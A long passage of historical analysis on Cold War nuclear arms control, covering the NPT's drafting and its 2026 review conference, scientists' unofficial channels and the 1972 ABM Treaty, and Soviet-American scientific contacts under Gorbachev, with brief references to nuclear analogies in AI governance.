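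- It should seek a comprehensive test ban and an end to the production of bomb material, together with a freeze on missiles and bombers and cuts of perhaps 30 percent.

The members disagreed about the shared force itself. Several thought something like it might be essential to keep West Germany from building a bomb. Others thought it would be enough to consult the Germans more closely about nuclear planning, and a third group wanted to put more weight on German reunification. The committee agreed that a treaty was worth having, but not on how to remove the main obstacle to it.

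Johnson received the report on 21 January 1965 and publicly thanked the committee's members for their "patient and searching counsel" in his *Statement by the President to the Members of the Committee*. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had privately warned him that Rusk had "real doubts" about the recommendations, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. Bundy advised him to reserve his position. Johnson then ordered that nobody outside a small circle of senior officials should see the papers without his approval in each case. The committee had also supplied a 13-page draft of a presidential directive to put its advice into effect, but Johnson never issued it.

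### Did the committee change American policy?

The historian Francis Gavin argues, in a Belfer Center summary of his work, that the Gilpatric Committee's recommendations helped to transform American policy and paved the way for the treaty. The 2025 task force goes further and credits the committee with establishing the policy that the United States still follows, but it presented itself as the committee's successor, so it had some reason to judge the committee favorably. Arms Control Wonk's *The Gilpatric Committee Report* (2009) describes the report as the most important in its field to have received so little notice.

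The record up to the summer of 1965 does not support the stronger claim. Foster's agency had already made most of the committee's main arguments. Its August 1964 paper called for an intensified effort to reach a treaty, pressure and inducements for individual countries, possible security guarantees, and special attention to India. In December, a month before the committee reported, McNamara told Foster that he supported a more intensive effort. The committee may even have caused a short delay, because the Joint Chiefs argued that month that a new initiative would pre-empt its conclusions.

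The first real progress came in April 1965, when Foster pointed out to his colleagues that the shared force still had no charter, though one had been due by the end of 1964. He warned that the United States might end up with neither the force nor a treaty. He proposed wording that would neither forbid nor permit the transfer of weapons to a group of states, and the senior officials agreed to tell Moscow that they had such a treaty in mind. The progress depended more on the decline of the force than on anything the committee had discovered.

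The policy remained unsettled even after that. In July the State Department instructed its representative at NATO to defend the possibility of a future European nuclear force, and it deleted a sentence from Foster's agency saying that the policy was under review. Washington also opposed a British draft treaty that would have ruled out such a force unless a nuclear state kept its veto.

Miller (2015) argues instead that the shift came about because the Chinese test made American officials fear a chain of new nuclear states. A government can tolerate the bomb in a friendly country if it believes that other countries will not follow. Once it fears a chain, a rule for everyone makes more sense. The committee's report fits this explanation almost perfectly, but so do the agency's papers, and the same test had led Johnson to appoint the committee.

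The committee probably anticipated the shift and made it more respectable. Critics would have struggled to dismiss McCloy, Dulles and Gruenther as naive about Soviet intentions. But even without the committee, Foster would have been arguing for a treaty and the shared force would have been losing support. Showing a larger effect would require evidence that Johnson or Rusk changed position in 1966 because of the report, and the president's secrecy order had limited who could use the report.

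### Private drafting in 1966 and 1967

By the second half of 1966 the shared force had few serious supporters. NATO was instead setting up a Nuclear Planning Group, which would give West Germany a voice in planning but no weapons. Some members of Gilpatric's committee had preferred a similar alternative. In May the Senate had passed John Pastore's resolution in favour of a treaty, so Johnson knew more about his domestic support than Byrnes had in 1945.

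American and Soviet officials worked on the text in private that autumn. The official forum, the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, suited this approach. It had five NATO members, five from the Soviet bloc and eight non-aligned countries, and the two superpowers chaired it jointly. Attempts to set up working groups had failed, so the two chairmen handled much of the committee's business in meetings with each other.

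The sentence on transfer was the hardest to negotiate. In 1963 Moscow wanted to prohibit even "incidental access" to nuclear weapons by other states, while Washington wanted to prohibit only transfers into the national control of a single state. The final text bars nuclear states from transferring weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". A jointly owned fleet would have been a recipient, so Moscow could say that the treaty had ruled it out. But the article does not cover consultation among allies or weapons that stay under their owner's control.

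The United States kept nuclear bombs under American guard at air bases in West Germany, for German aircraft to carry in a war. The Soviet Union had long condemned such arrangements. The United States argued that no transfer took place in peacetime because Americans kept control of the bombs, and that the treaty would no longer apply if war broke out. It also told its allies that a united European state could inherit British or French nuclear weapons, since that would be succession, not transfer. Soviet officials learned of these interpretations and chose not to contest them formally.

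Like Foster's proposal of April 1965, the formula let each government leave out what the other would not approve, so neither had to concede in public. The United States had given up little, because by then it no longer expected to build the fleet. The wording still mattered, because an explicit ban on existing NATO arrangements would have lost Washington its allies' support, and Moscow could not have explicitly approved those arrangements.

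On 24 August 1967 the two chairmen presented identical drafts at Geneva, with the third article, on safeguards, left blank. Moscow wanted IAEA inspectors to check every non-nuclear country, but the members of Euratom, the European Community's atomic body, wanted to keep their own inspection system. The chairmen filled in the article in January 1968 by letting countries make agreements with the IAEA either individually or together, which allowed Euratom to negotiate as a group.

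### What the other countries obtained

The August draft reflected the interests of the people who wrote it. It recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy and provided for one review conference after five years. Disarmament appeared only in the preamble, and the treaty was to last indefinitely. As early as 1965, Sweden, India and others had wanted to tie non-proliferation to a test ban and other limits on the existing arsenals, but both superpowers had answered that such measures were a separate matter.

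Once the text was public, other governments could amend it. Proposals or comments came from Brazil, Britain, Burma, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Egypt, the U.S. Department of State history shows. They obtained four changes of substance:

1. Countries able to do so would have to help others develop peaceful nuclear energy, in addition to respecting their right to it.
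2. A new Article VI obliged all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.
3. Members could hold further review conferences at five-year intervals.
4. The treaty would last 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it.

These changes gave non-nuclear countries grounds to complain and regular occasions to do so, but little means of enforcement. Article VI requires only negotiations on disarmament and sets no timetable. Inspections are compulsory only for countries without bombs. India had sought a guarantee against nuclear attack, but the treaty contained none, and India never signed it. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear countries gave up the bargaining power that an expiry date had provided.

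### Was it a cartel?

Critics have long described the NPT as a cartel, in which the countries that had nuclear weapons agreed to keep others from getting them. The treaty recognises as nuclear states only the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a similar objection to proposals for AI, which is that control by a club of technologically advanced states would deepen inequality between countries.

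American documents partly support the charge. In 1964 Seaborg, at the Atomic Energy Commission, saw no alternative to a non-proliferation policy because anything else would mean a loss of American control. Gilpatric's committee worried about waning influence and recommended "strong pressure" on countries such as Germany, India and Japan to join. The advantages also extend to the institutions around the treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology.

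Defenders reply that the NPT has 191 parties, nearly every state in the world, and that a country without a bomb gains if its neighbours have none either. Two hostile neighbours might each prefer to stay non-nuclear but build a bomb for fear that the other will. A treaty with inspections can spare both countries the expense and danger, regardless of what the superpowers gain from it.

Membership numbers alone are weak evidence that countries without nuclear weapons saw a benefit in the treaty, because some governments joined or stayed under pressure. The United States threatened to end its security relationships with Taiwan and South Korea when they pursued nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. The early history is stronger evidence. Ireland pushed for an agreement while Washington was still unenthusiastic, and in July 1964 African leaders declared themselves ready to renounce nuclear weapons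 and asked for an international conference. They evidently saw a benefit before there was any superpower draft to sign. Critics who call the treaty a cartel are right about who wrote its core and who kept the weapons, but that does not explain why countries outside the cartel had asked for a ban.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz summarises, contrast the NPT with the Baruch Plan, which Moscow rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their view, the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping further spread. They infer that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share a view of what stability would mean. The contrast is useful but incomplete, because Washington and Moscow could already destroy much of each other's territory in the early 1960s, and the German question still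 held up a treaty for years. The NPT was also easier to accept than the Baruch Plan because it did not require either of them to give up weapons.

### The treaty after the 2026 review conference

Review conferences adopt a final document only by consensus, so a few governments can block one. The eleventh conference met in New York for four weeks and ended on 22 May 2026 without agreement. It was the third failure in a row, after 2015 and 2022, and Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) dates the last success to 2010.

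The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four versions of a text, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that diplomats from 130 states took part and that the draft shrank to eight pages. The immediate obstacle was apparently language on Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on including. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear states for resisting meaningful new steps on disarmament. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, thought agreement seemed within reach until the end. Even so, a text without new disarmament commitments would not have addressed the oldest complaint about the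 treaty.

The NPT remains in force, and a failed conference does not release its members from it. But 98 of them have also signed or joined the newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Belfer Center task force attributes this partly to frustration over disarmament. It fears that export controls, sanctions and inspections will become harder to apply if non-nuclear countries conclude that the nuclear states will accept no limits themselves. It also judges that governments could not build the treaty and its institutions from scratch today.

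## Unofficial talks, a secret channel and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

On 1 July 1968, when the NPT opened for signature, the American and Soviet governments announced that they would negotiate limits on their long-range nuclear missiles and on defences against them. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began late in 1969. In May 1972 they produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each country gave up the right to defend its whole territory against missiles. Some Pugwash scientists believe they had persuaded the Soviet government of this idea years earlier, in private meetings. Their case is stronger than the one for the test ban, but the scientists did not negotiate the treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, worked out much of the final bargain in secret conversations.

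### How a defence could speed up an arms race

An ABM system uses radars and interceptor missiles to destroy warheads in flight. Suppose that country A has 100 warheads aimed at country B, and that B builds 40 interceptors, each with an even chance of stopping one warhead. On average B will stop 20, so 80 will get through. A could restore the original damage by adding 20 warheads, but it does not know how well the interceptors work. A cautious planner will assume that all 40 succeed and add 40 warheads. If the interceptors then stop only 20, 120 warheads will arrive, which is 20 more than if B had built no defence.

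The example assumes that an extra warhead costs less than the interceptors needed to stop it, and that A cares about keeping the damage at its original level. Both were roughly true of the United States in the 1960s. The Soviet Union built 64 interceptors around Moscow, and von Hippel writes that the Americans responded with missiles carrying several warheads each, adding thousands of warheads to their arsenal. They probably overreacted. According to *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* (1969), an American intelligence memorandum, the United States had already built or planned enough to overwhelm a far larger Soviet defence than analysts expected.

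Missile defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. If country A attacks first and destroys 70 of country B's 100 missiles, A's interceptors have to stop only the 30 that B can still fire back. A system that would be nearly useless against a full attack might then tempt a government to strike first, and its rival would know this.

American specialists worked out these arguments at home. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, treats them as an epistemic community with several factions. In his account, the American government adopted their ideas as its basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. One member, Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, had directed the staff of a government study of nuclear defence in the 1950s. The work convinced him that no defence effort, however large, could feasibly protect Americans in a nuclear war.

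These people had unusually good access to the president. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists Wiesner among the outside advisers who discussed missile defence with Johnson, Defense Secretary McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three others in the group, Kistiakowsky, York and Gruenther, had served on Gilpatric's committee two years earlier.

### Kosygin's objections

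Later that January, Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, proposing talks to "curb the strategic arms race". Kosygin had not yet replied when he visited London in February, where British ministers argued for stopping missile defences. *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (Weiss, 1967) records the conversation from notes that a British diplomat let Weiss take. Kosygin called the American position "obscurantism and misanthropy". McNamara had pointed out that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and Kosygin asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way".

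Kosygin told the British that he fully understood how one side's defences could prompt the other to build more offensive weapons, but he argued that nuclear war would be neutralised if every country could perfect its defences. He also expected, reasonably, that any money saved on defences would go into offensive weapons. But he said he did not want to build ABM systems, because they were very expensive.

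In public, Kosygin said that defensive systems could not be considered a cause of arms races. Anderson (1967), in *Russians Agree to Missile Talks* in The New York Times, noted that Pravda, the party newspaper, gave a softer version six days later. In that version, Kosygin had declared the government ready to discuss avoiding a new race in both offensive and defensive weapons. On 27 February Kosygin wrote to Johnson that his government was "prepared to continue the exchange of views", according to the U.S. Department of State. It is hard to know whether Soviet leaders were divided or merely wanted to keep their options open.

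Kosygin met Johnson in June at Glassboro, New Jersey. *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro* (Read, 1967), an American summary, describes Kosygin as "still shocked" by McNamara's remarks about cost. Over lunch, Johnson had McNamara explain the problem to Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) calls "bemused". Kosygin said he would agree if the talks covered offensive and defensive weapons together. McNamara replied that this was what he had proposed, but Kosygin still seemed to think the Americans wanted to limit only defences. Kosygin also said he saw little prospect of progress while the Vietnam War continued.

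That August, Dobrynin told the American ambassador in Moscow that the lunch had been a mistake because the large audience had inhibited McNamara, who had been much more convincing when he and Dobrynin talked alone. Dobrynin also hinted that Soviet military men had been using technical arguments that diplomats could not dispute. Answering those arguments required someone in Moscow with technical expertise, and senior scientists were the obvious candidates.

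### How the argument reached Moscow

American officials and scientists had begun to raise the subject three years earlier. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes Dobrynin's recollection of a lunch on 16 January 1964 at which William Foster suggested that both countries give up large ABM systems. Foster said one would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. The same month, American scientists argued against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical, but by the end of the year, after several informal meetings with Americans, he had become more sympathetic, according to two American scientists who saw him before and after those meetings.

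Timerbaev (2023), then a young official in the Soviet foreign ministry, recalls how some of these approaches reached senior leaders. His superior, Kirill Novikov, thought an effective defence was virtually impossible to build and would provoke the Americans into adding weapons. Novikov told him to collect every report of an American proposal, including those made to Soviet participants in Pugwash. In late 1965 or early 1966, Timerbaev took the file to Gromyko. Almost the next day, Gromyko signed a request for the Politburo to order a study, though he crossed out the three-month deadline.

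The request caused an uproar. Aleksandr Shchukin, a scientist and one of the main thinkers behind the Soviet ABM programme, summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked him, with some sarcasm, how anyone could forbid defence. Nevertheless, on 18 March 1966 Dobrynin received instructions to ask about an agreement covering both offensive and defensive weapons. Foster was unenthusiastic about combining the two.

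This is a rare case in which a route from unofficial contacts to a government decision can be traced. It is unclear how much the scientists added, because their reports sat in a file with those of Foster and other officials, and Novikov seems to have held his views independently. Still, the route suggests that private scientific contacts helped the foreign ministry make its case against the military.

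The main unofficial channel was the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, led by Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, an engineer and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Its members often met after Pugwash conferences, in much smaller gatherings where they could return to the same argument. For about three years after 1964, they had little close contact. Millionshchikov tried to arrange a meeting in Moscow in late 1966 but failed to get permission, which he blamed on the fighting in Vietnam.

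Permission for the meeting came in the autumn of 1967, apparently "from the top", according to the National Security Council's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967), which contains a CIA report and an informal comment. Soviet scientists had told Americans that year that their biggest obstacle was the military establishment, which Kosygin always seemed to listen to. Millionshchikov wanted no publicity because he feared China would use the meeting for propaganda. American officials took the invitation as a sign of interest but warned that it might be a "fishing expedition" before official talks.

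The American group acted with its government's knowledge. Doty (1967) wrote to McNamara in October that he and his colleagues had always kept Washington informed and had benefited from official briefings. He had heard that Kosygin had cleared the meeting, and that official talks were unlikely before the 1968 American election but scientists could start at once. On 5 December several of the Americans met officials to prepare. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), most of the specialists on the Soviet Union there thought the best result would be to bring Moscow into official talks. Two days later Doty sent Millionshchikov a summary of American concerns and a list of questions.

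### Three days in December 1967

The meeting opened in Moscow on 28 December. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), a confidential record, names seven Americans and ten active Soviet participants. Several other Soviets sat at the back and said nothing. The Americans included Wiesner and Kissinger, who was then both a Harvard professor and a White House consultant. Shchukin attended, so at least one leading opponent of limits heard the American argument in person.

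Doty argued that both countries needed forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, but that neither should be able to win by striking first. Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer, then explained the "thin" defence that McNamara had announced in September. It would stop only a few warheads and might work against China, but not against the Soviet Union. Ruina added that Soviet defences had made it hard for Americans like him to oppose an American system. This was useful information about politics in Washington, but a Soviet official might have dismissed it if McNamara had said it in official negotiations.

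Shchukin asked whether the Americans were claiming that missile defences had caused the United States to develop multiple warheads, and said that if so, he disagreed. George Rathjens, a weapons analyst, said that this was happening and that the United States might be overreacting. Wiesner, who favoured cutting each side to a small retaliatory force, said that defences would then be especially unsettling, because with only 100 or 200 missiles on each side, even a modest defence might stop most of a retaliatory strike.

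The Americans had changed their position as well. Vladimir Khvostov, a Soviet historian, was pleased to hear them discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which he called very different from what he had heard at Udaipur. Wiesner agreed that the Soviets had been asking for this for some time. Accounts that describe the study group as Americans teaching Soviets about strategy omit this change in the American position.

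The Vietnam War nearly overshadowed everything else in the talks. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa called it a great gulf between the two sides, and Millionshchikov could not imagine an arms agreement while it continued. But the two governments signed one in 1972, while the United States was still bombing North Vietnam.

### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

Von Hippel puts the claim most simply: American scientists convinced Soviet scientists, who then convinced their leaders. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista defends it most fully in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which Kraft and colleagues call the only in-depth study to place the Soviet Pugwash group in international politics. Evangelista uses interviews, memoirs and records to show that the scientists had access to senior leaders, used it at important moments, and held views that the government later adopted. At a 1967 conference,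 for instance, a Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limits and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and political leaders noticed the disagreement.

The evidence that Americans changed some Soviet scientists' minds is fairly good. Whether those scientists then changed policy is much harder to show, because there is little record of what they told their leaders. Soviet officials came to use the American argument in negotiations, but it may only have been a convenient way to signal that they wanted a deal. Kubbig (1998), using sources that earlier researchers had not examined systematically, finds that Pugwash was historically important as a forum for communication but had clear limits.

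The timing does not show whether the unofficial talks influenced Soviet leaders. Dobrynin's instructions of March 1966 came after the first Pugwash discussions, which fits Evangelista's account, but also after two years of approaches from American officials. The December 1967 meeting needed permission from the leaders it was supposed to influence. By then the American decision to build a thin defence had changed the situation, and the CIA, commenting on the invitation, noted that the Soviet response to that decision had leaned towards negotiation.

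Soviet leaders had other good reasons to accept limits. Their programme was expensive and did not work well. Khrushchev boasted in 1962 that his interceptors could "hit a fly in outer space", but the CIA noted that Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky described ballistic missiles used in large numbers as "practically invulnerable" that same year. An American briefing, *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), suggested that Moscow might also have learned from the "missile gap", when exaggerated claims about Soviet missiles had mainly provoked an American build-up. The United States might also win a race to build defences.

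How much the scientists' strategic argument mattered depends on what Soviet leaders believed about the technology by 1970. If all their advisers thought an effective defence was impossible, Leonid Brezhnev and Kosygin could give one up without losing much and gain an agreement they wanted for political reasons. The argument would then have made little difference. If some advisers were still optimistic, the leaders needed a reason to give up something that might work, and the scientists had supplied one. The surviving evidence does not strongly favour either explanation. Even in the second case, Soviet leaders could have heard the same argument from American negotiators, whom they had less reason to trust.

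Scholars also return to this episode because it looks like a success. It can show how an unofficial dialogue might influence a government, but it provides little evidence of how often such dialogues do so. It is reasonable to conclude that the scientists probably made an agreement more likely, but claiming that the treaty would not have happened without them goes too far.

### The Senate and Safeguard

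American politics also pushed towards a deal. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara (1967) had announced a thin missile defence but warned against a large one aimed at the Soviet Union. The army planned to place some of the nuclear-armed interceptors near big cities. Von Hippel describes how suburban residents objected and Congress began to listen to scientists who said the system would be easy to defeat. In March 1969 Nixon moved most of the planned defence to missile fields and renamed it Safeguard.

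Opposition continued. That August the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it. The amendment would have failed on a tie anyway, but the result showed Moscow that the American programme was continuing with weak political support. Nixon could offer to give up Safeguard in return for Soviet concessions, as long as he did so before Congress cancelled it.

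*Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), from Kissinger's office, advised defenders of the agreements to say that Safeguard would be limited in any case and that an ABM race might not get political support. On offensive weapons, the notes similarly argued that the Soviet Union was producing missiles quickly, while the United States could not race it in numbers until 1978. The critics of Safeguard had therefore weakened Nixon's bargaining position, but they had also given him a strong reason to settle.

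### The channel between Kissinger and Dobrynin

By the end of 1970 the official SALT talks had stalled. The two governments had swapped positions since 1967, when Kosygin refused to discuss defences without also discussing offensive weapons. Now the Soviets wanted a treaty on defences alone, and the Americans, worried by the Soviet build-up, insisted on limiting both.

Kissinger and Dobrynin had been meeting privately since early 1969. From January 1971 they worked on this problem, while Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, kept negotiating without knowing what they had discussed. On 20 May the two governments announced a compromise. They would concentrate that year on the ABM treaty the Soviets wanted, and at the same time agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons, which would give the Americans a temporary freeze on missile launchers.

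Secrecy let Nixon keep a concession from the Joint Chiefs and Congress until he had something to show for it. It also spared both delegations from abandoning positions they had defended for months in front of each other. Each side knew that the other's envoy spoke for the leadership, which removed the risk of a misunderstanding like Khrushchev's over the black boxes in 1962.

Excluding the official delegation caused problems, most seriously over submarines. Kissinger had left it unclear whether the freeze would cover missiles on submarines, and had given Dobrynin the impression that Washington did not much care. The American military wanted them included, because the Soviet Union was building missile submarines quickly and the United States was not. Kissinger had to reopen the question, and he settled it with Brezhnev on a secret trip to Moscow in April 1972. The final terms allowed the Soviet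 Union 62 modern missile submarines and the United States 44. Smith's experts would probably have noticed the ambiguity a year earlier, although they might not have obtained better numbers.

Private channels also leave poor records. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, which introduces his and Dobrynin's accounts of their meetings, Kissinger recalls Dean Acheson's rule that nobody comes out second best in his own memorandum of a conversation. Kissinger usually reported to Nixon face to face and helped design his own instructions, while Dobrynin wrote for a chain of officials in Moscow. Their accounts differ even on how often they discussed China. Without a second American in the room, other officials could not easily check what Kissinger had promised.

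Kissinger took part in both the Moscow meeting of 1967 and the secret channel, but nothing in the compromise of 1971 required the earlier meeting. In Moscow he had certainly heard the Soviet demand to treat offensive and defensive weapons together, and he had seen Shchukin resist the American argument. By then, however, he had already studied nuclear strategy for a decade.

### The treaty and its end

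Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972, along with the interim freeze on offensive missiles. The treaty allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the two countries reduced this to one area each. Each country would use its own satellites and other equipment to check the other's compliance, which avoided the dispute over inspectors that had troubled earlier talks.

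The Senate consented to the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. It was less happy with the freeze, which left the Soviet Union with more launchers, and Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that future treaties not limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. Congress accepted Kissinger's private bargain, but the bargain made it harder to win support for the next agreement.

The freeze also limited launchers but not warheads, a gap the scientists had foreseen. In Moscow in 1967, Wiesner had asked whether a missile with several warheads should count the same as a missile with one, and had reluctantly concluded that counting launchers was the only practical method. Both countries went on adding warheads after 1972, and Kosygin's prediction about where the money would go was roughly right. The treaty probably slowed the arms race less than its supporters had hoped, since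 neither government was close to building an effective national defence. But it established a habit of negotiation and let each government plan its forces with less fear that the other would suddenly deploy a shield.

American support for the treaty weakened after the Cold War. The National Security Archive wrote in 2001 that Nixon's officials had valued it as a check on the Soviet nuclear threat. By then the White House wanted to scrap it eventually, and that December President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice. He wanted a defence against small attacks by countries such as North Korea and Iran, much as McNamara had wanted one against China. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never entered into force.

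## Soviet and American scientists in the Gorbachev years

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, when nuclear arms talks had produced nothing for years. By the end of 1987 he had signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of missiles and allowed Americans near secret weapons sites. Some of the Americans who argued about missile defence in Moscow in 1967 were still talking to Soviet scientists. They now dealt mostly with Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who could take an idea straight to Gorbachev. This period is better documented than earlier cases because Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who worked on weapons policy, kept copies of many internal papers.

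### How Velikhov gained access

Velikhov had advised Soviet leaders since Leonid Brezhnev's time. He was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and had worked on laser weapons, so he could judge military projects that most diplomats could not. In the late 1970s the government asked him to examine a Soviet plan for interceptors in space. He and his colleagues found serious flaws, and the work stopped in 1979. Much of this comes from his recollections in Spencer's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, and he may exaggerate his importance.

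Velikhov named three foreign channels: a joint arms control committee of the American and Soviet academies, the Federation of American Scientists, and the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Sciences. The joint committee met twice a year and included Paul Doty, who had led the American side of the 1967 talks. Velikhov also founded a separate committee of Soviet scientists because some American groups did not want to work with the official academy. He was already convinced that nuclear weapons should be abolished, but he said the foreigners gave him scientific evidence and the experience of people who had dealt with such weapons.

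The academies' committee met in Washington in March 1983, a week before President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). SDI was a research programme on missile defences, some of them in space, and critics called it Star Wars. The scientists had just chosen a ban on space weapons as a promising subject. That August the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, suspended tests of anti-satellite weapons, and Velikhov claimed some of the credit. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* partly supports him, describing the suspension as a continuation of earlier Soviet policy and a reaction to the efforts of scientists abroad.

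Direct access also let mistakes reach Gorbachev as easily as good advice. In a note added to the interview, the physicist Frank von Hippel wrote that Velikhov once wrongly told Gorbachev that instruments could detect nuclear warheads from kilometres away.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985. Reagan would not join him and cited doubts about verification, so Velikhov proposed letting Americans check that the tests had stopped. Velikhov recalled discussing the idea at a seminar in Copenhagen, and again in early 1986 with foreign parliamentarians whom von Hippel had brought to Moscow. Thomas Cochran was a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Tom Cochran (NRDC), 1995* (1995), he remembered making the proposal himself. Several people probably had the idea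 at about the same time.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Soviet Academy signed an agreement in May 1986. It allowed American scientists to set up three seismic stations within 125 miles of the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists to do the same in Nevada on land the US government did not own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*. Governments had failed to agree on a similar arrangement in 1963, when they argued over black boxes.

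The Soviet military opposed the project, and Velikhov recalled officers calling it treason. Others complained that the United States was offering nothing in return. Velikhov thought this missed the point, because the private American group was trying to undermine its own government's case for testing. As he told it, the Politburo asked for further study after the Americans and their equipment had arrived in Kazakhstan. When he asked Gorbachev afterwards what to do, Gorbachev told him to "follow the discussion", and Velikhov went ahead.

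The documents suggest a more orderly decision. In *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated 9 July, the day the Americans began work on their first station, the Central Committee backed the scientists' agreement and put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side. It also accepted a memorandum of 25 June from six senior figures, including Defence Minister Sergei Sokolov, so the military had agreed on paper, whatever its officers said in private. The military also obtained a condition that the Americans would switch off their instruments if Soviet tests resumed, as Hoffman (2010) explains in *The Glasnost tours*. The resolution ordered the party's propaganda department to arrange a Pravda interview with Velikhov and a television report, so the leaders evidently expected publicity as well as data.

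American officials were less welcoming, and in October 1986 they refused to let Soviet scientists visit the sites for their equipment because the scientists did not represent their government, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Velikhov said he overcame the refusal through Charles Wick, who ran the US Information Agency. He told Wick he was surprised that Reagan's government would discourage private initiative, and Wick took a letter from him to the president.

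The project measured the difference in rock between the two test sites that would have skewed the limit proposed in 1960. According to Velikhov, seismic waves weakened about twice as much in Nevada as in Kazakhstan. He thought this explained American accusations that Moscow had broken a later limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests.

The seismic monitoring project did not bring Reagan into the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing. An international panel of scientists met Gorbachev in July 1986 and urged him to extend the moratorium beyond 6 August, according to the news report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. He did, but the Soviet Union resumed testing the following February. The project may have had more effect on Congress. Representative Edward Markey displayed the first seismogram in the House, which voted that summer to join the moratorium. Von Hippel connects the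 project to the end of American testing in 1992 and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996. But the Cold War had ended by 1992, which gave Congress other reasons to stop testing, and the treaty has still not entered into force.

### Reykjavik

The boldest disarmament plan of these years came from the Soviet General Staff. Its chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, secretly had a small group draft a programme to abolish all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev made it public in January 1986. Savranskaya and Blanton report in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the drafters thought the Americans were very unlikely to accept, and that if they did, the Soviet Union would still have an advantage in conventional forces.

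Gorbachev took the plan to abolish nuclear weapons more seriously than the people who wrote it did. Many American officials dismissed it as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive (2016). He wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". Most of Reagan's allies and much of his government opposed abolition.

Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, with a few advisers. Gorbachev accepted Reagan's 1981 proposal to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, meaning land-based missiles that could cross a continent but not an ocean. He also stopped asking for British and French weapons to count toward the limits, and agreed to cut or even eliminate the Soviet missiles in Asia. The leaders discussed halving their long-range arsenals and eventually abolishing nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev offered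 all this as a single package that included strict limits on SDI. Reagan refused to confine SDI research to the laboratory, and they parted without an agreement.

Reagan afterwards wrote in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that he and Gorbachev had substantially narrowed their differences, but he called the single package a major step backward. According to the National Security Archive, Politburo notes show that Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's terms for SDI research by 30 October. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, was then about to weaken Reagan.

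Because the Reykjavik summit was small and private, both leaders could go further than their governments would have allowed in formal talks. They could also come close to making promises they might not have been able to keep. American visitors told Akhromeyev a few months later that Congress would never have ratified an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons. In Putnam's terms, Reagan was discussing a deal outside his win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home. After Reykjavik, each leader knew that the terms for intermediate-range missiles were much closer to what both countries could accept.

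### Untying the package

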